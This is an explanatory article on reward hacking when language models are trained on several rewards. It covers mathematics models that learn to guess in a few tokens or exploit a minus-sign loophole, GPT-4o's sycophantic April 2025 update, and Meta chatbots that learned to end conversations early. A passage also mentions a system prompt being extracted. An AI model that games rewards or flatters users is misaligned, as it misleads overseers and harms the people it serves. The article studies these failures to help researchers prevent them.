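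But separate normalisation favours whatever is rare, including a rare shortcut. In a group with four long correct solutions, one short wrong answer and three long wrong ones, the short wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.65, while each correct solution gets only +0.62. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model was in a similar position, with about 5% of its responses correct and about 1% short, so the method favoured brevity early in training.

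Two further gaps remain. If no response in a group is correct, the correctness channel contributes nothing, and training reinforces the short answers at full strength, as it does under a small weight. If a group has seven short wrong answers and one long correct one, the two channels cancel and every advantage is zero. MO-GRPO collapsed in all four columns of the table.

GDPO, a related method, also normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises again. It did better in Yuan and colleagues' tests, where accuracy ended at 52.5, compared with 37.5 for the plain sum, though even GDPO left the model slightly less accurate than before training. Their problems were easier, since the untrained model already solved over half of them. Most groups would then contain a correct response, so the correctness reward would usually still provide a training signal. This fits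 the calculations of Li and colleagues, in which separate normalisation gave no lasting protection when serious attempts succeeded 75% of the time or less, at any compatibility up to 0.6. However, the two methods are not identical, and neither group ran both.

### Constraints and minimums

A constraint treats the auxiliary reward as a quota. The version that Li and colleagues tested asks for at least half of all responses to earn it, and adjusts the weight ν accordingly:

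R = correctness + ν × auxiliary reward

new ν = the larger of 0 and ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − share of responses earning the auxiliary reward)

The weight starts at 0.5. If every response is short, the weight drops by 0.025 a step and reaches zero after 20 steps, after which the model trains on correctness alone.

Even with the quota, Qwen3-4B finished the brevity run with nine-token responses and a pass@4 of 0.222. Removing the incentive for brevity did not restore the reasoning, presumably because the policy had almost stopped producing long solutions that training could reinforce. Correcting a reward halfway through a run may therefore come too late. On the Llama models, however, the same rule kept accuracy above 60% with the brevity reward. The quota also protects the wrong objective, because it sets a minimum for brevity. Li and colleagues did not test a minimum for correctness.

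Taking the minimum of the two rewards led Qwen3-4B to guess, even though a wrong guess earns nothing. A response earns 1 only if it is both correct and short, so a long correct solution earns nothing either. Before training, only 0.3% of the model's responses were correct and short. A bare guess is right about one time in five on these problems, which makes guessing the easiest way to earn any reward. The model could have done better, since it produced correct short responses a third of the time under the gated rule.

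With the minus-sign loophole, taking the minimum of the rewards gives no reward on the 95% of problems whose answer isn't negative. The smaller model learned slowly from the remaining 5% and stalled at 0.387, and the larger one collapsed.

### Weights that follow the scores

AMRP recalculates the weights as training goes on. For each channel it keeps a running average score μ, a standard deviation σ, and the latest change in the average, Δ. At the default settings it computes:

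- shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5 × (mean of all channels' averages − μᵢ))
- volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ ÷ μᵢ
- progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5 × Δᵢ)

Softplus(x) is ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and increases with x. Each reward's weight is its product S × V × P, rescaled so that the weights average 1. A reward therefore gets more weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

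Suppose every score is 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.25, format and length each average 0.95, and these averages are not changing. The weights are then about 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 each for format and length. A correct solution that is long and untidy earns 2.73, and a wrong answer that is short and tidy earns 0.27. With equal weights, the correct solution would earn 1 and the wrong answer 2.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, AMRP was the only rule under GRPO that left the Qwen3 model more accurate than before training. An earlier adaptive method that gives more weight to low-scoring rewards reached 43.5, far below AMRP's 60.7. Removing any one of AMRP's three factors lowered its score by 3.6 to 4.5 points. Such similar drops are a little surprising, because the factors differ a great deal in strength (in the example above, a three-point drop in a score would raise its progress factor by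 only about 11%). Some of the difference between the drops may be chance variation between runs.

However, nearly a third of the model's answers missed the required format, and on AIME more than half did. Yuan and colleagues explain that long solutions to hard problems often hit the token limit before the model had closed the required markers.

They also tested AMRP on questions that the model must answer with citations. On one set of long-form questions, training on the plain sum of rewards lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8 while nearly doubling its citation score. AMRP raised correctness to 65.3. However, the training reward and the test score follow the same benchmark, so part of that gain could come from learning which answers score well.

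AMRP's main weakness is that it does not distinguish a primary reward from the others. It gives more weight to rewards with lower scores, including faulty ones. Before training, Qwen3-4B earned the minus-sign reward on 0.5% of responses and the correctness reward on 4.9%. With those starting values, the formula gives the minus-sign loophole a weight of about 1.53 and correctness about 0.47. Neither study reports such a run, and the weights would shift as the scores changed, but a model that finds the loophole quickly might keep exploiting it even then. A developer can multiply the weights by fixed preferences, but when Yuan and colleagues did so to favour accuracy, the result was 60.2, no better than without them.

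### Credit only for correct answers

Li and colleagues propose a rule called Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). With one auxiliary reward it is

R = correctness × (1 + λ × auxiliary reward) ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the value they used, a response scores 0 if it is wrong, 0.5 if it is correct, and 1 if it is correct and also earns the auxiliary reward. Short wrong answers therefore score no higher than long ones. If every response in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whereas in a weighted sum any positive weight on brevity would reinforce the short wrong answers. Unlike the minimum, this rule still rewards a correct solution that is too long, so the model can learn from it.

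TAG came close to correctness-only training in all four columns of the table and matched it in the two with the loophole. On Qwen3-4B, responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone, and pass@4 was about five points lower. In programming, TAG kept correctness at 0.595 under the speed reward, and average running time fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds. The 30-billion-parameter model reached 66.3% accuracy with the brevity reward and 71.1% with the minus-sign reward, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone.

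The gate does not protect correctness completely. Suppose a long attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q and a short one with probability p. With λ = 1, the long attempt earns q ÷ 2 on average and the short one earns p, so training favours the short attempt whenever p is more than half of q. Li and colleagues prove that TAG always leads to the task-focused action in their three-action model, but this case cannot arise there because both actions have the same chance of earning both rewards.

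Something similar may have happened with Llama. Under the brevity reward, TAG's accuracy was 65.7% on the smaller model and 62.7% on the larger, while rewarding correctness alone gave 76.6% on both. On the larger model, TAG did not clearly beat the constraint, which also stayed above 60%. A smaller λ should reduce such losses, since short attempts would then have to be nearly as reliable as long ones. Li and colleagues varied λ on only one model, from 0.25 to 4, and accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% with no clear trend.

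TAG also changed how the smaller Qwen3 model failed. About 7% of its responses were short and wrong after training on correctness alone, compared with 39% after TAG, even though such responses earned no reward. The model had apparently learned to be brief on problems it could solve and was also brief on those it couldn't. A long wrong attempt sometimes contains useful steps, though a user might not mind a quick failure.

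The rule needs one reward that should take priority. These experiments used short trial runs on each reward separately to choose it, and the result was correctness every time. That choice is safe in mathematics when an exact checker scores the answers. In open-ended conversation, the primary reward would usually be a score from a learned model, and if that score is easy to game, the gate would let through responses that game it. Li and colleagues also leave open what to do when several goals matter equally, as helpfulness and safety might.

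So far, the main tests of TAG and AMRP come from the researchers who proposed them. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods, and both studies are recent preprints. The case for TAG is stronger when a task has a reliable checker and a clear order of priorities, because TAG removes the reward for wrong answers, while AMRP only reduces it. AMRP is easier to apply when no reward clearly comes first.

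### When another reward helps

Adding rewards can also reduce hacking. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators with reinforcement learning. One of their rewards, GenEval, automatically checks whether a picture contains the objects and arrangement the prompt asked for. A model trained on GenEval alone drew the right objects but often left out the background. When the researchers added a score from a model of human preferences, the image generator still drew the right objects, and the scenes became richer.

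Liang and colleagues claim only that the second reward delayed the hacking and made it milder. With long enough training the shortcuts could still take over, so they recommend stopping early. They support this with example pictures and give no measured rate of hacking. Training with three equally weighted rewards (the third measured how well the picture matched the text) brought their larger model to 0.924 on GenEval, compared with 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone and 0.201 before training. Equal weights, which ruined the mathematics models, did little harm to the hardest reward here. The KL penalty again helped little. It slowed training, but models with and without it showed similar hacking once they had reached similar rewards.

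The difference seems to depend on how the second reward scores the first one's shortcut. A picture with no background scores well on GenEval but badly on human preference, so adding the preference score makes that shortcut less rewarding. In the other case, the brevity reward encourages behaviour that correctness alone would have discouraged, because a bare guess scores badly on correctness but perfectly on brevity. A developer can check for this before training by writing out a few likely shortcuts and scoring them on every reward.

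Rewards that rise and fall together are also fairly safe to add up. Yuan and colleagues trained models on scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated. Training on the plain sum raised all three scores, with none falling at the expense of another. On Qwen3-4B, their average rose from 57.9 to 78.9, and AMRP added only 0.6 more. These results can't show whether the answers really improved, because the same reward model supplied the scores for both training and the final test.

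Some extra rewards are penalties aimed at a known trick. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, worked with multiple-choice medical questions. Their models were supposed to reason inside a marked block and then answer, but sometimes put the bare answer in the block or wrote their reasoning outside it. The composite reward was

R = 1.0 × correctness score − 0.5 × penalty for revealing the answer − 0.3 × penalty for text before the block

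A program detected revealed answers by measuring how closely the reasoning resembled stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". After training on 1,000 questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model broke the format in 5% of its responses, compared with 23% for a fine-tuned version without the penalties. On questions from a different source, the rates were 20% and 45%.

The Llama results were weaker. Violations fell from 11% to 6% on familiar questions but rose from 32% to 36% on unfamiliar ones, where accuracy also dropped from 20% to 15%. Each test had only 200 questions, and the reported spreads are wide. A more serious problem is that the program that measured violations used the same phrase comparison and word count as the penalties, so a model that learned to reveal the answer in other words would have counted as free of violations.

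A penalty can be as unsafe as the equivalent bonus. In GRPO, taking a point from every long response produces exactly the same advantages as giving a point to every short one, because advantages depend only on reward differences within a group. The medical penalties are less dangerous because a model can easily avoid them by doing honest work. It can reason properly inside the block without losing accuracy, whereas it has to give up the brevity reward to write a long solution to a hard problem.

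To guard against a faulty score, a developer can train an ensemble of reward models to judge the same quality and use their average or lowest score. If one of three models overrates confident nonsense and gives it 8 while the others give it 2, the average is 4 and the minimum is 2, so the nonsense loses to an honest answer that all three score at 5. Using the minimum makes sense here because the scores all estimate the same thing, so there is no trade-off to make between them. Ensembles work less well if all the models learned the same bias from the same kind of data. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors. An ensemble would not have helped with the models that learned to guess in nine tokens, because every member would have counted the tokens correctly.

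## How did a thumbs-up signal help make GPT-4o sycophantic?

A program can count tokens without error but can't check whether a conversation helped someone. When OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that new rewards had weakened an older one, which resembles what happened in the experiments with brevity and format.

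### What went into the update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year between the model's launch and May 2025. OpenAI says its engineers often test many small training changes separately, combine them in a single model and then evaluate that model for release.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. No user is there to rate a response written during training, so a developer would normally train a reward model to predict the click. OpenAI has not published how it turned the clicks into a score.

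*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then tested these on a sample of users, and a version the company called HH did best.

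### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved both intelligence and personality. Complaints began right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". When the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman asked for comments on an outline, ChatGPT called her material "a game-changer". She writes in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) that she enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

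The behaviour went beyond compliments. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives along with the user's messages. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

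*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the prompts from before and after the change, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the old phrase was not to blame, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The phrase had initially looked like the cause, and an OpenAI employee had said publicly that the original system message had unintended effects. The new prompt was a stopgap while the company replaced the model.

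The replacement, a version from late March called GG, also had problems. Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included GG. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, nevertheless promised users "more balanced behavior". OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

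### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said it believed the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs reward had probably amplified the shift. Memory had also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

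OpenAI doesn't say what its primary reward signal measured, though it was probably a learned score rather than an exact check. Adding a new reward can weaken the influence of either kind, even if the older reward keeps its weight, because training optimizes only the total.

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward scores them 0.7 and 0.5. The thumbs reward scores them 0.4 and 0.8 and has a weight of 0.3. Suppose also that a memory feature lets the flattering answer mention the user's circumstances, which raises its primary score to 0.6. (All these numbers are invented.)

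| Changes in the update | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs reward only | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Memory only | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The flattering answer earns the higher reward only when both changes are made, so an engineer who tested them one at a time could conclude that each was safe. This may be what OpenAI means when it says that changes which looked good individually tipped the model toward sycophancy when combined. But separate testing doesn't explain the decision to release the model, because OpenAI also evaluated the changes together.

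The public evidence for OpenAI's explanation is thin, and how much the thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. OpenAI called the explanation an "early assessment" and published it four days after starting the rollback. It listed three changes, but the list was incomplete. Measuring the effect of the thumbs reward would require an ablation, which means repeating the training without that change and measuring sycophancy again. OpenAI has not published an ablation, the weight it gave each reward, or curves showing how each reward moved during training.

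Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams who reviewed what went into HH reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is consistent with the published account, but it also comes from OpenAI, and the article doesn't describe the tests behind it.

GG, the March version, was also sycophantic, which makes it harder to blame a single cause. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have affected GG. But it may not have been entirely new. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, whereas on 2 May it called the reward an addition. User approval also shaped the training in other ways. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, researchers showed users millions of pairs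 of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. Most likely, GPT-4o already leaned towards pleasing people and the April changes pushed it further. If so, removing the thumbs reward alone would have left some of the problem in place.

### What the release review measured

HH went through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
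| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Expert testing | Conversations with experienced model designers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs, choices between paired answers and patterns of use, among a small number of users | Positive |

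None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, prohibits sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman that the document has an entire section on it. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

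Most of OpenAI's safety evaluations tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm, so they did not cover a model that praises an ordinary user's business plan too much. OpenAI also had some tests for false statements and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress, not to block a release.

Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and the accounts differ on how clearly they said so. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a sharper warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them the team had said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts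 could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding of the review. In that case, OpenAI's staff had correctly identified the problem, but the company had no procedure for acting on it.

A few testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision. The users' response also mattered commercially. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success inside the company, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH users were more likely to return daily.

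### Why the A/B test was not an independent check

The A/B test measured approval by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and training had rewarded the model for earning the same kind of approval. If flattery raised the reward because users like it, flattery would also raise the test result, even though the test showed the model to real people who had no part in the training.

An invented example shows how far the result can mislead. Suppose the users who click give a thumbs-up to 90% of sound answers and 30% of unsound ones. A model that gives sound answers 80% of the time then has an approval rate of 78%. Now suppose an update makes the model flatter people and cuts its share of sound answers to 70%. Flattered users approve of 95% of the sound answers and 70% of the unsound ones, so the approval rate rises to 87.5%. Without flattery, a model would need to give sound answers about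 96% of the time to match that rate. The A/B test can't distinguish between these two models, even with more users, because they would only make the measured approval rate more precise.

The test was still worth running, because a reward model that predicts clicks can be wrong about what people like, and a trial with real users would expose a model that had learned to exploit those mistakes. In HH's case, the reward model's predictions seem to have been right. Users did like the answers, but people can like an answer that doesn't serve them well.

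The other two measures did not add much protection either. People may choose the more flattering of two answers for the same reason that they click on a thumbs-up, and they may come back the next day to hear more. Since flattery can produce all three favourable results, they are weaker evidence than they appear. Return visits are especially hard to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it shows that heavy use is not proof of benefit.

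It is unclear why the public reaction was so much worse than the reaction in the test. The loudest critics may not have been typical users, and OpenAI has not said whether the average user's ratings fell after the release. The appeal of flattery may also fade with time. Goldman was pleased at first and had doubts only later, so an early rating would have missed them. OpenAI favours a similar explanation, saying that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

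### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its two statements OpenAI promised to:

- revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction
- change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and test more widely whether models follow the Model Spec
- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems with personality, reliability, false statements or deception as reasons to stop one, even when the A/B results look good
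- give more weight to expert testers
- improve its A/B tests and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations
- give users more control over ChatGPT's personality

The promise to stop a launch based on expert judgement most directly addresses the April failure, because a warning already existed then. The promise about feedback concerns the training itself, but it is vague, and OpenAI did not say it would stop using thumbs as a reward. Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no technical detail about either. It also said OpenAI still watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful.

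Adler doubted that any quick fix would work. He told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". A new sycophancy score would be another proxy, and a model could learn to do well on it while flattering people in ways the score doesn't measure.

The commercial pressure continued in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A business target like this can influence which candidate model a company releases, even though it isn't a training reward.

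OpenAI has since published measurements showing less sycophancy in later models. It claims that sycophancy fell by more than two-thirds in GPT-5, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. Eight US states sued the company in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's agreeable design can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the allegations.

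When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model only on 13 February 2026. The Decoder describes users who regarded GPT-4o as a friend or therapist, including a man who said it had talked him out of suicide. It also describes lawsuits that blame the model for suicides and breakdowns. Users' attachment had lasted for months, which suggests that relying on short-term feedback was not OpenAI's only mistake. GPT-4o might also have scored very well on long-term satisfaction if the company had measured it by asking people whether they still liked the model or by counting how many came back.

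## What other deployed systems have shown the same pattern?

OpenAI has published no ablation for its GPT-4o update, but Meta has run a similar comparison on one of its chatbots. It trained three versions with different weights on a reward for user reactions, then tested all three on real users. Other developers have described similar problems in their products, usually with weaker evidence about the cause.

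### Meta's reward for hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can attach a heart to any of its messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward. They first trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's response and a label for whether the user gave it a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in the training data. On later conversations, the reward model scored a message with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time.

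They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using three rewards. Two reward models based on expert annotators' judgements scored helpfulness and safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third reward was the predicted chance of a heart, and the versions differed only in its weight, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. An A/B test assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

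| Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Unsafe responses in safety tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts remained rare in every version, at about 1,000 per million messages at baseline, 1,097 with the small weight and 1,280 with the large one. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over baseline is about 0.7% to 18.7% with the small weight and 18.7% to 37.4% with the large one. These intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user can give several hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

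Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Both come from the helpfulness reward model, and no user rated the answers for helpfulness. A percentage of such a score is also hard to interpret, because only differences between scores affect which response the reward model prefers. In the standard formula for these models, a response that scores d points higher than another wins with probability

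1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If the published figures are raw scores, the drop of 0.25 at the larger weight means the reward model gives a typical baseline answer about a 56% chance of being preferred, and the drop of 0.07 means about 52%. By this measure, the loss of helpfulness at the larger weight is real but moderate, and much smaller than the collapse in the mathematics experiments.

It is less clear why helpfulness fell. Han and colleagues generally found that the heart and helpfulness scores rose together, so the two goals may not conflict much. They explain the fall by the limited training budget, since training that goes toward earning hearts can't go toward helpfulness. If that is right, adding an unrelated reward with the same weight should lower helpfulness by a similar amount, but they did not report such a run.

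Safety got slightly worse, but by about the same amount at both weights. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a valid one, so the reward model gave some valid refusals low scores. The researchers filtered such examples out of its training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The chatbot also learned from the heart reward to end conversations before the user had finished. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the largest weight kept answering with "Bye!" and good wishes for the day.

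Han and colleagues traced this to the way people use hearts. Users often give one to end a pleasant conversation, so the heart goes to the chatbot's farewell even if the user is grateful for something it said earlier. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model learned this association, and training the chatbot to maximise the model's score made farewells more common where they made no sense.

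The researchers had checked whether a reward model could learn from this kind of label. They took a public dataset of paired responses, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it according to whether people had preferred it to the other. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained in the usual way. But because the responses were chosen at random, the labels didn't depend on the prompt. Hearts depend heavily on the conversation. That dependence led to the unwanted goodbyes, and the check left it out.

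The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by about 2.1 percentage points between the baseline and the largest weight. If each of these extra messages earned hearts at twice the average rate, the total would rise by about 2%, compared with the 28% observed. Most of the gain probably came from a change in tone. The researchers found the responses more cheerful, with more exclamation marks but almost no change in length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

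The smaller weight made the shortcut less frequent and less obvious but didn't remove it. Han and colleagues say that the version with this weight showed no visible reward hacking, and they consider it a good balance. But it said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one of their examples, it responded to a greeting by telling the user "It was nice chatting with you".

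They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. One way to write this is:

- reward = predicted chance of a heart, if the helpfulness score is above a threshold
- reward = 0, otherwise

A farewell would still earn the reward when the user wants to leave, but not when the user has just said hello. The idea resembles the correctness gate that Li and colleagues tested in mathematics, but it uses a learned score instead of an exact check. It would also require a change to Meta's training, which used a separate set of prompts for each reward. Responses to prompts from the heart set received no helpfulness score, so that part of the training did not penalise unhelpful goodbyes. Han and colleagues left the proposal for future work.

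### Whether hearts predict anything else

Meta chose hearts because they were associated with users staying. Han and colleagues compared users' feedback on their first day with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14, controlling for factors including how many prompts each person sent and how often they generated images on the first day. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

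This correlation among users doesn't show that training for hearts keeps people coming back, because someone who likes the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect could be tiny. The largest weight raised the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, and ten percentage points is more than 350 times that increase. If the heart ratio means hearts per message, the same relationship implies that the odds of staying would rise by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no retention results from the A/B test, and a chatbot that ends conversations early might well lose users.

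The reward model was much better at predicting hearts themselves. The researchers ran ten earlier chatbot models on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each model's average predicted score with the change in hearts in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. None of the ten had been trained directly on the heart reward, so this first check didn't show whether the predictions would stay accurate for a model that had.

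The later A/B test suggests that the reward model still predicted users' reactions accurately when the chatbot said goodbye too often. The average predicted score rose by about 18% with the smaller weight and 33% with the larger one, and both rises fall inside the confidence intervals for the actual gains in hearts.

Han and colleagues propose using the predictor to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. On its own, the predictor would have passed the version with the most goodbyes. They also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and thought it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

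### An engagement model that went backwards

Another group at Meta tried predicting whether users would react to a response with a heart, but decided not to use those predictions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers also tried to predict thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals were noisy, and the researchers used only the thumbs-up and continuation predictors, to help select example responses for fine-tuning. Their main reward came from annotators who judged which responses were more engaging.

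Annotators' preferences did not prevent overfitting. Before each release, the researchers measured how often a reward model preferred the new version's response to the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons on user conversations. Version 12 won 70.7% on user conversations but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In a week-long A/B test, it did no better than its predecessor at getting people to use the product (+0.05%), and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2%.

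Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit and raised engagement again. But the researchers also changed the annotation guidelines and the training data, partly to reduce a surge in emojis, so we can't tell whether the limit helped. Emojis don't explain the whole failure, because their use had already risen sharply in version 11, which was successful.

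The developer in this case wanted engagement, but with Version 12 a higher reward score no longer brought more of the engagement it was supposed to predict. This differs from Meta's heart reward, which did increase hearts but had a poorly chosen target.

### Goblins from a personality setting

In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that its models were mentioning goblins more often. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The company was not alarmed at first, but a larger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted another investigation, which pointed to an optional personality called "Nerdy".

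The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", almost 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This alone doesn't show that a reward was the cause, since Nerdy's instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. They might have led to some mentions of goblins without any special training.

OpenAI therefore used its coding tool Codex to compare how its rewards scored responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and other responses to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward with no such preference would do so in roughly half. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined or how large the difference in scores was.

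The comparison controls for the task but not for other differences between the responses. An answer that mentions a goblin may also contain more jokes, and the jokes may have raised the reward. Training would still make the model mention goblins more often, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of the whole response, including words that only happened to appear alongside the quality the developer wanted.

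The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI measured goblin mentions during training with and without the instructions and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. To use invented figures, if mentions rose from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses, they might rise from 0.01% to 0.03% of ordinary ones. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so a change learned in one setting can carry over to another.

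The habit could also spread through training data, because developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after losing that personality.

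OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added a stopgap instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentions of the creatures it lists and any other animals unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

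Goblin mentions dropped when the Nerdy personality was removed, but this is weak evidence about the reward's effect. Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of the mentions, so removing those responses would cut the total by about that much even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI has not reported retraining a model without the reward, and it doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from shared parameters and how much from reused data.

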